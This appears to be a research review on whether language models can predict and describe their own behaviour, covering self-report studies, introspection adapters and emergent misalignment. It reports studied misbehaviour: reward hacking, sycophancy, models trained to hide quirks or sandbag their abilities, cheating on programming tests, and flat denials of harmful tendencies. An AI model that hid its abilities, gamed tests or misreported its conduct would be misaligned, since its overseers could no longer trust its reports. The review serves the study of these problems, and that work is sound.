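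Asking models directly how they will behave fails almost completely as a way to predict their behaviour. Their answers are stable when repeated, so random variation can't explain the failure. Different models also give similar answers. Among the smaller models, self-reports on DiscrimEval correlated .74 with other models' self-reports and .35 with the reporting model's own behaviour on the tuning conditions. On PropensityBench, every model gave the same flat denial.

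A model predicts its own behaviour better when given its own record, but an outside model given the same record does better still. The only outside model was Claude Sonnet 4, which may just have been better at reading tables. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. Models scored .24 on average when reading their own record and .25 when reading another's. On these figures, a model has no special ability to interpret evidence about itself.

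Including the exact items helps more, raising the correlation by .22 over the direct question in paired comparisons. A full explanation of how the test works, without the items, did not help, so the useful information is in the items. When the items are included, asking about "capable AI agents in general" works as well as asking about the model. The difference is .03 in favour of the general question (95% interval −.03 to .10).

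The original general and personal questions differed in several details of wording. In a follow-up on the smaller models, the researchers rewrote the description in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. The personal and general versions then differed by .01, whether or not the models saw the items.

The .35 for other models' answers should be interpreted more cautiously because it is based on the average of many models' answers, and averaging cancels noise. Comparing models one at a time is fairer. With the items in view, a model's answers correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with another model's behaviour. This .02 difference is about what one would expect if the answers described AI assistants in general.

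The method in the last row scores higher than any form of asking, but it takes a lot of work because someone has to measure other models under the same conditions.

### How much of a rate belongs to one model

A model can show knowledge specific to itself only where it behaves differently from other models. The model-specific share measures this difference as the part of the variation in a model's rates that other models' rates don't account for. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that it ranges from about .04 to .97 across the nine evaluations. The two lowest shares are for evaluations built from exam questions. Models tend to give in to pushback in the same subjects.

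| Evaluation | Direct self-report | Self-prediction with items | Other models' measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | −.11 | .26 | .31 |
| PropensityBench | .00 | .06 | .46 |
| Capability | .06 | .43 | .83 |
| Sycophancy | .03 | .37 | .67 |
| Reward hacking | .02 | .29 | .89 |
| τ² policy | .01 | .11 | −.09 |
| τ² transfer | .08 | .22 | .38 |
| MASK | .08 | .20 | .73 |
| Agentic misalignment | .19 | .18 | .30 |

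Where the share is near zero, as it must be for reward hacking, a failed self-prediction is very weak evidence about self-knowledge. A failure on τ² policy, which has the highest share, should be much stronger evidence, because other models' rates there don't help predict a model's own rate.

τ² policy has only seven conditions, and the correlation between two unrelated sets of seven numbers falls between about −.75 and .75 in 95% of cases. The share is also uncertain, because with so few conditions a weak match with other models could be partly chance. PropensityBench (.62) and τ² transfer (.69) also have large shares and few conditions.

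That leaves DiscrimEval, with a share of .76 and 33 conditions, as the best place to look for self-knowledge. Direct self-reports there correlated slightly negatively with measured rates. When the model could see the items, the correlation was .26, close to the .31 obtained by using other models' measured rates as the predictor. If the two predictors drew on different information, some of the .26 might be specific to the model.

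### A small signal beyond the shared part

Blandfort and Pawar tested for this with a partial correlation, which removes the cross-model baseline's contribution from both the predictions and the measured rates, then correlates what remains. For direct self-reports, the correlation was .04, with an interval that includes zero. For predictions made with the items, it was .12, with an interval from .05 to .20. The correlation was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation. DiscrimEval (.15) and Sycophancy (.21) account for most of the effect, though the researchers hadn't planned the sycophancy analysis in advance.

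The correlation of .12 is the study's best evidence against a purely generic explanation, but it accounts for only about 1% of the remaining variation. It can also reflect anything the other models' rates miss, including an ordinary good understanding of the test questions.

A sharper test subtracts a model's answer about AI agents in general from its answer about itself. If asking a model about itself adds self-knowledge, the difference should be larger where the model's own rate exceeds the other models' average. Blandfort and Pawar ran this test four ways on the smaller models. The two questions produced different answers and ranked the conditions differently, but the correlations were between −.03 and .05, all consistent with zero.

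One result from the tuning conditions suggests what might explain the .12. The researchers showed each model the exam questions from Capability and asked it to predict how a named model would score. These predictions fitted the predictor's own accuracy (.28) better than the named model's (.21). Apparently, a model that reads a question to predict another model's answer starts working out its own, and this influences the prediction. A model could have this kind of information without any record of its habits.

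In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic similarly proposes that models in earlier self-prediction experiments predicted themselves better than other models because they have access to their own learned concepts, and that the results don't require explicit awareness of their own processing. In Blandfort and Pawar's final test, however, the advantage in predicting a model's own behaviour over other models' behaviour did not hold. It fell from .17 to .03 on Capability and from .21 to −.11 on PropensityBench.

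### Favourable answers in the first person

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general changes the rates they give. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they gave for themselves were 15 points lower (interval 11 to 19). The gap was 9 points when the models could see the test items. On Capability, where a high rate is desirable, they gave higher rates for themselves, by 7 points without the items and 2 with them. On DiscrimEval, where neither a high nor a low rate is flattering, there was almost no difference. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, so it did not test a prediction made in advance.

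The models' explanations suggest why. A model tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer exactly zero when asked what it would do. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model estimates a frequency, reasoning for instance that assistants give too much weight to what a confident user says. In the wording experiment, 72% of models' direct answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about assistants in general.

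The models also denied the behaviour more firmly when the description was more incriminating. When one question explicitly described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0%. Missing information can't explain that drop, because this question gave the model more information.

Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, removes most of the downward bias in their estimates but does not make the estimates more accurate. Across all nine evaluations, the average absolute error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the personal one. For reward hacking, models without the items overestimated the rate in AI agents in general by 31 points, while their estimates for themselves were only 2 points too low on average.

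The lean towards positive answers may not be specific to self-description. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) asked three models whether a prompt gave an impression of warmth or coldness, and of competence or incompetence. When the question addressed the model in the first person, the answers were so consistently positive that their accuracy was barely better than chance. Third-person versions produced more accurate answers, with one model right about warmth 80% of the time. Since these judgements were about the prompt, "would you" questions may bring out general politeness as well as flattering claims about the model.

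### Frontier models

More capable models might have better self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier models with smaller ones on only DiscrimEval, Capability, Sycophancy and reward hacking, because some frontier models almost never misbehaved on the evaluations that give them tools. Direct self-reports from frontier models scored .02 higher than those from smaller models, with an interval from −.12 to .17.

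That interval is wide, given that direct self-reports averaged close to zero on these four evaluations. The data are consistent with frontier models being noticeably better at them, though still poor. The researchers had hoped to show that any advantage was below .05 but report that they couldn't. Across all twelve entries, accuracy on the exam questions correlated at .48 with the quality of direct self-reports (p ≈ .12). This could be a real trend or a coincidence, particularly as there are few models and three of them appear twice.

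There is somewhat better evidence that any improvement doesn't come from self-knowledge. When shown the items, frontier models scored .36 and smaller models .32, but the frontier models' answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. A little reasoning helped two of the three frontier models with this task, and it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general.

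Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models whether they would succeed at given tasks. All were overconfident, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, with Claude models a partial exception. Blandfort and Pawar's Capability result also showed overconfidence, with models overestimating their accuracy by 7 points once they saw the questions. Judging whether one will get a question right also takes knowledge of the right answer, so for models of any size it tests subject knowledge as well as self-knowledge.

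### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training does not reward a model for describing itself accurately, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach models to do this. They chose the tendency to say yes as the behaviour for models to describe. Some models endorse a statement more often when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The size of this gap differs a good deal between models, which makes it a suitable target.

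They measured the gap over 151 categories of question and fine-tuned each of four open models on examples of its own rates. In each example, the model saw a few questions of one kind and had to predict how many of 100 such questions it would answer yes to. After fine-tuning, all four models predicted their own gaps much better on 40 categories kept out of training. The correlation rose from .76 to .95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −.17 to .72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

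The training also changed the gaps. A model that has learned to describe its earlier behaviour may no longer behave that way, and training it on the new behaviour could change it again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated .95 with its behaviour before training but only .85 with its new behaviour. Testing the predictions against the original measurements would therefore have overstated how well they described the trained model's behaviour.

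Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed most after training, and Blandfort and Pawar say that its predictions about itself still partly describe the earlier model. Their table suggests the reverse, because the predictions correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (.93) than with its old behaviour (.74). Either way, a researcher has to measure the behaviour again after training before scoring the predictions.

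The gains were mostly limited to what the researchers had trained. On DiscrimEval, direct self-reports improved for all four models, by .41 for Gemma. But training had also made Gemma more typical, so other models' rates predicted its behaviour .12 better than before. Subtracting that leaves a gain of .29 for Gemma and .07 to .14 for the others. There was no consistent improvement on Capability or Sycophancy.

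A second experiment used 30,000 examples to repeat the training on single replies introduced by Binder and colleagues, then tested the same models on rates of behaviour.

| Model | Accuracy on single replies | Direct rate predictions (r) | Rate predictions with items (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | .18 → .19 | .45 → .50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | .13 → .20 | .23 → .24 |
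| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | .03 → −.03 | .20 → .14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | .02 → .04 | .40 → .33 |

Qwen more than doubled its accuracy on single replies, but its rate predictions barely improved. A high score on single replies is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict rates.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation. A property of the next reply is present in the computation that produces the reply, so the model only has to learn to report it. A rate over many situations isn't present in any single computation, because it exists only as the result of running the model many times. Training can therefore only teach the model to associate a kind of question with a number. This would explain why gains don't spread from replies to rates, or from one kind of behaviour to another.

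This explanation may be too strong. A tendency to say yes presumably affects each answer, much as the weight on price affects each choice of flat, so a model could in principle report the tendency without adding up cases. Plunkett and colleagues' models reported weights they had been trained to have, though no training example stated them, so training does not always have to supply the number.

Experiments could test this dispute. Blandfort and Pawar suggest training a simple classifier on an open model's internal activity to see whether that activity reveals the model's rate of behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a related criterion, whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share the same internal computation. Either test could distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that has it but doesn't use it.

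### From "no better than generic" to "no self-knowledge"

The averages suggest that asking the personal question instead of the general one adds at most about .03 to the correlation on these evaluations. This does not show that models know nothing about themselves in particular. The .03 limit is also probably a little too low, because the study calculates its intervals as if the 93 combinations were independent, although three models appear at two settings each and three evaluations share the same exam questions.

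The general question may also draw on information about the model itself. If a model begins to work out its own response when it reads a test item, it will draw on that response whether the question says "you" or "a typical assistant". Equal results on the two questions would then hide some self-specific information. The comparison between models guards against this, since such information should make a model's answers fit its own behaviour best. The advantage of .02 suggests that little is hidden, at least on average.

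The study drops nine combinations because of floor effects. In each, the model never misbehaved in any scored condition, and a constant rate can't correlate with anything. Three are on PropensityBench, where GPT-5.5 at both settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with some reasoning had measured rates of zero. Those models also predicted that they would never misuse a tool. On this evidence they were right, but the correlation leaves these predictions out. The smaller models made the same prediction and were wrong, so the frontier models' correct predictions don't show that they had any better grounds for them.

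A rate of zero can have several causes. Anthropic reports substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour on its original blackmail scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment evaluation. If deliberate training produced the zeros, they are not evidence about tendencies that training didn't target. The model might also recognise a well-known test and behave better than it would elsewhere, which Blandfort and Pawar could not check. Recognition could distort which conditions looked worst, but it is unlikely to explain why self-reports of harm were too low. If models behaved worse outside the tests, their reports would be even further below the true rate.

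Models might also be able to predict their rates but withhold them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a survey method in which the model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in. Comparing lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimated rate without the model having to state it. The method used about half of the study's prediction queries and produced a correlation of .00 (interval −.09 to .10).

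When Llama-4 Maverick was asked in slang and told that models do this all the time, it stopped denying everything on PropensityBench, and its answers correlated .47 with its behaviour. The same wording produced nothing useful from other models. So trained denial does hide some information, but this result doesn't show that the information is about Maverick in particular.

Some models rated themselves most resistant to sycophancy in the subjects where they gave in most. Blandfort and Pawar used results from other conditions to decide when to reverse a model's answers. This raised the correlation from .23 to .35 for one form of question, which showed the model items from two subjects and asked where it would be more likely to give in. An auditor with some measurements of behaviour could use such answers, but one who took them at face value would look for sycophancy in the wrong subjects.

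The measured rate of giving in to disagreement may not reflect a single disposition either. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven frontier models. In some trials the user asserted the opposite answer, and in others the user challenged the model without asserting one. Ranking the models by sycophancy gave almost unrelated orders for the two kinds of message. Blandfort and Pawar used only messages that asserted the opposite answer, so a model asked in general terms whether it gives in to disagreement could be describing how it responds to the other kind. This can't explain errors when the model is shown the exact message.

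### Evidence from other methods

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) asked models about their intentions in a specific task, which in people predict behaviour better than broad personality traits do. When a model answered and then acted in the same conversation, its stated intentions predicted its behaviour substantially, though this may reflect consistency with what it had just written. When models answered and acted in separate conversations, self-reports still matched behaviour for implicit bias but not for sycophancy. The one signal that Blandfort and Pawar's planned tests found beyond the cross-model baseline was also for bias, so bias may be a partial exception worth testing with the same controls.

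*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves instead of asking them for numbers. The researchers put each description into another model's instructions and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely that model's answers to 110 two-way choices matched those of the model that wrote the description. One choice was whether a headline should use a rounded or an exact figure. Without any description, a fresh copy of the describing model scored .979 and an unrelated model about .89.

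The descriptions did not help on average, at any length from 100 to 2,000 words. In one case, DeepSeek-V3's description of itself lowered the match between GLM-4.5-Air's choices and DeepSeek's from .886 to .831. The second models could follow instructions well enough, since a list of actual answers from the model that wrote the description brought the match to about .96. They could also use a good short description. When the researchers gave a model an explicit set of preferences to adopt, the description it then wrote raised the match by .185, almost as much as the original text of the preferences did (.198).

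The contrast between a model's existing preferences and assigned ones is striking, but the model had the assigned preferences written in its prompt when it described them. The failure with existing preferences may also be partly due to the format. Descriptions based on a record of the model's actual choices didn't help on average either, so even accurate information about a model may be hard to condense into a page of prose that another model can use.

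## Describing implanted quirks and the side effects of fine-tuning

Claims that language models know their own behaviour rest largely on experiments with implanted quirks. Betley and colleagues started this line of work with *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a policy, such as taking risks, without stating the policy in the training data. Some of the models could describe the policy when asked about themselves.

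### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They implanted each quirk with an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

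| What the training examples taught | Large adapter in every layer | Smallest possible adapter in one layer | One fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a gamble instead of a smaller, certain reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Write code with security flaws | .82 | .85 | .87 |
| Get the user to say "ring" | .72 | .66 | .66 |
| Get the user to say "spring" | .68 | .56 | .61 |

The last two rows come from a game in which the model tries to get another player to say a secret word. The model wins if the player says the word, the model never says it, and the player can't guess which word was the secret one.

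Most of the questions were short. Models trained on gambles had to say whether they preferred risk or safety, or rate their appetite for risk from 0 to 100. In one question, they were told that they had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and had to say which way. Models trained on the word game had to pick their secret word from a list of ten, define it, or name a film with the word in its title.

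Reports were weakest for the word game, the most complicated behaviour. They also get much worse when a behaviour appears only in response to a narrow trigger (Wang et al., 2025, cited in Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*).

Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for untuned models, but one of their control experiments provides a rough baseline. They asked a model with implanted risk-taking about its code, and a model with implanted insecure coding about its risk-taking. Only 10 to 22% of the answers described the behaviour the model was asked about. The high scores in the table therefore depend on the model having the quirk it is asked about, and a general willingness to admit faults doesn't explain them.

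These results could still have a simple explanation. Fine-tuning on gambles may make a model more likely to give risk-related answers on any subject, so it could answer "risk" without treating the question as one about itself. Researchers could check this by asking the fine-tuned model whether AI assistants in general prefer risk or safety. Bozoukov and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

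### One direction in activation space

The smallest adapter is useful for seeing what fine-tuning changes. A layer of a model multiplies its input x, a long list of numbers, by a grid of weights W. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds a second term,

h = Wx + (α/r) · B(Ax),

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and α sets the strength of the addition. When the rank r is 1, Ax is a single number and B is a single list of numbers. The adapter can then do only one thing, which is to add more or less of the fixed list B to the layer's output. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, W would have 25 million entries and the adapter just 10,000.

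Bozoukov and colleagues found that this was enough to implant both the gambling and code quirks and to make the model answer questions about them accurately. They then removed the adapter and instead added a single fixed vector to the model's internal activity. A vector they optimised directly produced answers about as accurate as the adapter's. One they extracted from the adapter's typical effect did slightly worse, scoring .76 for insecure code.

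The vectors for the two quirks were nearly unrelated. When the researchers removed everything that the risk vectors shared with the code vectors, at least 92% of answers about risk still described the model correctly. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models may be adopting separate personas for separate subjects instead of gaining unified self-awareness.

The vectors do not establish that conclusion. If a model could already describe its preferences, fine-tuning would need to add only the preference, and there would be no reason to expect the vectors for two preferences to overlap. The results are equally compatible with the simpler explanation that the vector pushes every answer towards risk. Under either explanation, one change produces both the behaviour and the description.

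### Accurate choices with inaccurate reports

A model can also learn a policy well but describe it badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau found an example in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, which uses open models to repeat Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with fictional buyers. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences and saved copies of the model during training.

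In an early copy of the model, the weights behind its choices correlated at .82 with the weights the researchers wanted to instil, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. In a copy with three times as much training, the figures were .92 and .83. The additional training consisted entirely of choices, so the reports became accurate without any examples of accurate reports.

Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to choose about as well as the largest model, but never learned to report their new preferences. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between reports and choices became clearly negative. For example, a model that had learned to prefer quiet washing machines would tend to report a preference for noisy ones.

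Before any fine-tuning, every model except the smallest described its own preferences more accurately than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the models were using common sense both to make choices and to report their preferences. Training on random preferences then disrupted the agreement between choices and reports. For a time, the 32B model described its newly trained preferences less accurately than it had described its original ones.

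The early collapse may be limited to immediate answers. When the researchers let the saved copies reason in writing first, reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. Reasoning may have let the model access its new preferences, or, because it also reasoned before making the choices, similar reasoning may have led to similar answers in both tasks. The researchers didn't separate these explanations, and this was a single run.

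### Where a model stores its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues think that early in training the preferences were too near the end of the network for the model to state them. A model passes text through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A preference that enters near the end can still affect a choice between A and B. But to state the preference, the model has to turn it into a number with the right sign, and the layers that do this can't use a preference that enters after them.

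The researchers first tested this by removing the adapter's layers one after another. The removals affected the later, more accurate copy five or six layers sooner than the early copy, which suggests that its preferences had moved towards earlier layers.

The researchers then controlled which layers could store a model's preferences. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and reports its preferences inaccurately when all of them are trained. The researchers froze the later layers and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The models' choices still had correlations of at least .75 with the target weights, and their reports were markedly more accurate. To test whether training fewer weights explained the improvement, the researchers froze the early layers and trained the later ones instead. The models' reports were then unrelated or negatively related to their choices.

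This is good evidence that location matters, at least in this kind of model. Atkinson and colleagues call the rest of their account speculation, and they can't say why continued training moves preferences to earlier layers. Google's Gemma-4-31B partly fits the account. Its accurate reports also depended on early layers, but in the researchers' runs, reports either improved along with choices or never became accurate.

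They also asked whether an accurate reporter uses the same parts of its network for choosing and reporting. They trained small adapters on the early and late copies of Qwen3-32B, each teaching the preferences of one new character. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones, similarity averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones.

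However, the accurate reporters were all built on the late copy and the inaccurate ones all on the early copy, so some other difference between the copies might be responsible. Within the early copy, the characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately tended to have more similar patterns, but the correlation was only .20 and its interval almost reached zero. Even with shared components, the model may simply have learned facts about the characters, as in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment.

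### Adapters that make models describe their quirks

If a model has information about its quirk but doesn't report it, further training might get it to do so. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for this purpose. They attach it to a model that already has a quirk, and it changes how the model answers questions about itself.

Training such an adapter requires many models paired with correct descriptions of their behaviour. Researchers can create these pairs by implanting quirks, because they choose each behaviour before training it and can already describe it. For an untargeted tendency, someone would have to discover and measure the behaviour before writing a correct description.

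Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B. One played down fire risks, another mentioned tidal pools in every context, and a third introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. They trained a single adapter across these versions to describe each quirk in the first person. In a second stage, they trained it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

Without an adapter, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described the quirk in fewer than 10% of their answers, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. With an adapter, the smallest model described it in 37.7% of answers and the largest in 77.3%. The adapter had not seen the quirks in this test, but they resembled those it was trained on.

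These unaided scores are far below those for gambling and insecure code, probably in part because the questions were different. "Risk or safety?" mentions the behaviour, so the model only has to choose a side, while Shenoy and colleagues asked open questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Many of the quirks they studied also appeared only in certain contexts. An unaided model's success in describing one strongly trained, general policy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would describe implanted quirks in general.

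The researchers also attached their adapters to models that other teams had made in different ways.

| Models tested | Result with an adapter | Comparison | What reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a quirk (the AuditBench collection) | an investigating AI agent found the quirk 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool | any correct description for 6 models |
| 9 models that answer harmful requests written in code | harmful compliance found 57.8% of the time | – | the use of a cipher |
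| 1 model trained to exploit flaws in reward models | 16 of 52 behaviours described | 2 without an adapter | the aim behind them |
| 2 models that hide their abilities | 33.0% of answers claimed such behaviour | 15.8% for models without it | which abilities they hid |

The AuditBench result is weaker than its rank suggests, because the agent could also chat with the model and made ten guesses, any of which could count as a success. The model in the third row had learned dozens of habits that all served one purpose, scoring well with a reward model. Its reports listed some of these habits but never mentioned the purpose.

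The adapters also tend to report quirks from their training set in models that have no quirks of those kinds. These false reports are especially common when the model has no implanted quirk at all, and someone who wants to learn about untargeted tendencies would be working with such a model.

### Quirks that were there first

In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter could report older tendencies that it had not been trained to report. They used two AuditBench models as starting models. One gave uniformly positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and the other cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passed the tests. The team added new quirks to copies of these models and trained an adapter to report only the new quirks. They then attached the adapter to the starting model and asked about its behaviour.

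With the adapter, one model correctly described the older quirk in 8% of answers and the other in 10%. When the researchers instead added the same quirks after training an adapter, the figures were 22% and 26%. Neither model ever described its quirk without an adapter.

An adapter trained this way learns to report what distinguishes one fine-tuned copy from another. A behaviour that all the copies share never appears in a correct answer during training, so it is perhaps surprising that the adapter ever reports one. The drop is large, but researchers had deliberately implanted the older quirks too, so the experiment shows a disadvantage for behaviours that were present before the adapter's training began, whether or not anyone intended them.

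Shenoy and colleagues believe their adapters bring out knowledge that models already have. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common, and a change that simple can hardly contain descriptions of many different quirks. They leave open whether this counts as introspection in the strict sense.

### An adapter for each model

It is hard to predict when an introspection adapter will work on new models. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the published adapter on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours and one without. It always found the quirk in a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but never in one that switched entirely to French, where nearly every answer described a behaviour the model did not have. When the researchers implanted the French phrases with a different fine-tuning configuration, the adapter's success rate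 fell from 100% to 10%.

Their own method, SAR, trains a separate adapter for each model. They first record the model's internal activity on prompts from its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that should represent what the model learned. They then train the adapter to make the model's activity point partly in this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. Pushing too hard in this direction makes the model perform the learned behaviour, for instance by answering in French, so another part of the training keeps its answers in plain English.

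Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. Across the eight models, the average success rate was 66% for SAR and 39% for the introspection adapter. Invented behaviours made up 29% of SAR's answers and 59% of the introspection adapter's.

Both averages include the model without a hidden behaviour, which the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They counted an answer as correct if it said the model's replies were unusually thorough. Even without an adapter, the model gave such an answer on 55% of questions. Many assistants would probably describe themselves this way, so SAR's 72% on that model is weak evidence that SAR detected anything.

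SAR also fails to identify triggers. A model that switches to French when a special marker appears may report that it switches to French, but it doesn't report what causes the switch. Both adapters often reported a false cause, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish.

Anyone who uses SAR must have the fine-tuning data and could learn a good deal just by reading it, so the method is most useful when a model has learned something broader than its examples. One test model learned to give false answers to trivia questions and started giving false answers to other questions too. A judge model classified 420 of SAR's 500 answers about it as describing this broader tendency. But human raters agreed with only about 30% of such classifications across the three models tested this way.

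Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked whether SAR was merely repeating the data. They trained a new adapter for each of five stages of the French-switching model's training. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report before the model had started to switch languages reliably, and more than half did afterwards. The data was the same at every stage, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

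SAR's subtraction step can fail when a behaviour shows up even on ordinary prompts. In one model, trained to name former German cities, ordinary prompts also produced activity related to Germany. Subtracting that activity removed part of what the researchers were looking for, so they had to use the model's state before fine-tuning as the reference. A tendency from pretraining would be even harder to isolate, because no small dataset represents it and no earlier version of the model is without it.

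### Self-ratings after emergent misalignment

Side effects of fine-tuning are a closer match for untargeted tendencies than implanted quirks are. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful in unrelated conversations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether models can detect this change without the help of an adapter.

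They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to undo the effects by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. To measure harmfulness, they collected ten replies from each model to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept the most harmful reply to each prompt. The models rated themselves in several ways, including choosing between "harmless" and "harmful", giving a number, and answering an unrelated question in whichever language stood for the description that fit them. The table shows averages over the three sizes on a scale from 0 to 1.

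| Stage of training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | .07 | near 0 |
| Wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | .43 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Then secure code | .24 | .23 |

Across all 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. Vaugrante and colleagues take this as evidence that models can report changes in their own alignment, and suggest supplementing behavioural tests by asking models about themselves.

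The trivia models' self-ratings may have a more mundane explanation. Training taught these models to answer short questions incorrectly, and a model that had always described itself as harmless would answer incorrectly by calling itself harmful. Training on correct answers would then restore the old description. This would also explain why self-ratings of harmfulness fell so much further than measured harmfulness in the second stage. An auditor relying on the self-ratings would have thought these models were almost back to normal when they could still produce a good deal of harmful text.

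Some of that mismatch may come from keeping only the worst of ten replies. If a model gives a harmful reply 30% of the time, 97% of prompts will get at least one harmful reply among the ten. If retraining cuts the rate to 5%, 40% of prompts still will. The measure would fall by a little more than half, although the underlying rate had fallen by five-sixths.

Training on insecure code doesn't teach a model to answer questions wrongly, so the code models should be better evidence. Their self-ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness. But these models often gave irrelevant answers, such as pieces of code, and in two of the four rating formats the researchers scored ambiguous answers as .5, so a confused model would seem to rate itself as moderately harmful. The smallest code model also became slightly more harmful after the corrective training, from .21 to .23, but its self-ratings did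 not reflect this increase.

### Unplanned safety shifts in public models

Emergent misalignment is an unusually dramatic side effect, and Vaugrante and colleagues chose datasets known to cause it. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues looked for smaller changes in models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes. They downloaded 213 versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Some of the owners may have wanted their models to refuse less, so some of the changes may not be side effects.

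The researchers gave every model and its original version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful compliance. The shift in a category is

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model.

A positive shift means that fine-tuning made the model riskier. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models, either unaided or with one of two kinds of adapter, whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in each category. The standard kind resembled Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter, but each layer receives only the input to that layer. The second kind, which the researchers designed, also receives what the original weights compute and what fine-tuning adds, as separate inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

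| New to the adapter | Model family | Unaided | Always the commonest label | Classifier on internal activity | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 | 12.9 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Models | Gemma3 | 29.4 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Categories | Qwen3 | 26.7 | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Categories | Gemma3 | 23.2 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
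| Both | Qwen3 | 22.3 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Both | Gemma3 | 31.8 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

Unaided models were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They may have given almost the same answer every time, judging by a second score that Yoshida and colleagues report, which weights the three labels equally. The question is also hard because a model needs to know how the original version behaved to say whether it has become riskier, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't provide that information.

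The adapters did much better, but most of their advantage over always guessing the most common label appeared in tests where they could use general patterns. An adapter tested on new models in familiar categories may have learned how fine-tuning usually affects compliance with malware requests, for example. One tested on familiar models in new categories may have learned which models had become riskier overall, since a model that complies more often with requests for fraud and malware will probably also comply more often in the remaining categories.

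Neither shortcut is available when both the model and the category are new, and in that setting the standard adapter did slightly worse than always giving the most common label. The new adapter beat that baseline by 7.9 points on Qwen3 and 0.9 points on Gemma3. An ordinary classifier trained on the models' internal activity was competitive with both adapters in most conditions, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that this task alone doesn't establish a clear practical advantage for adapters.

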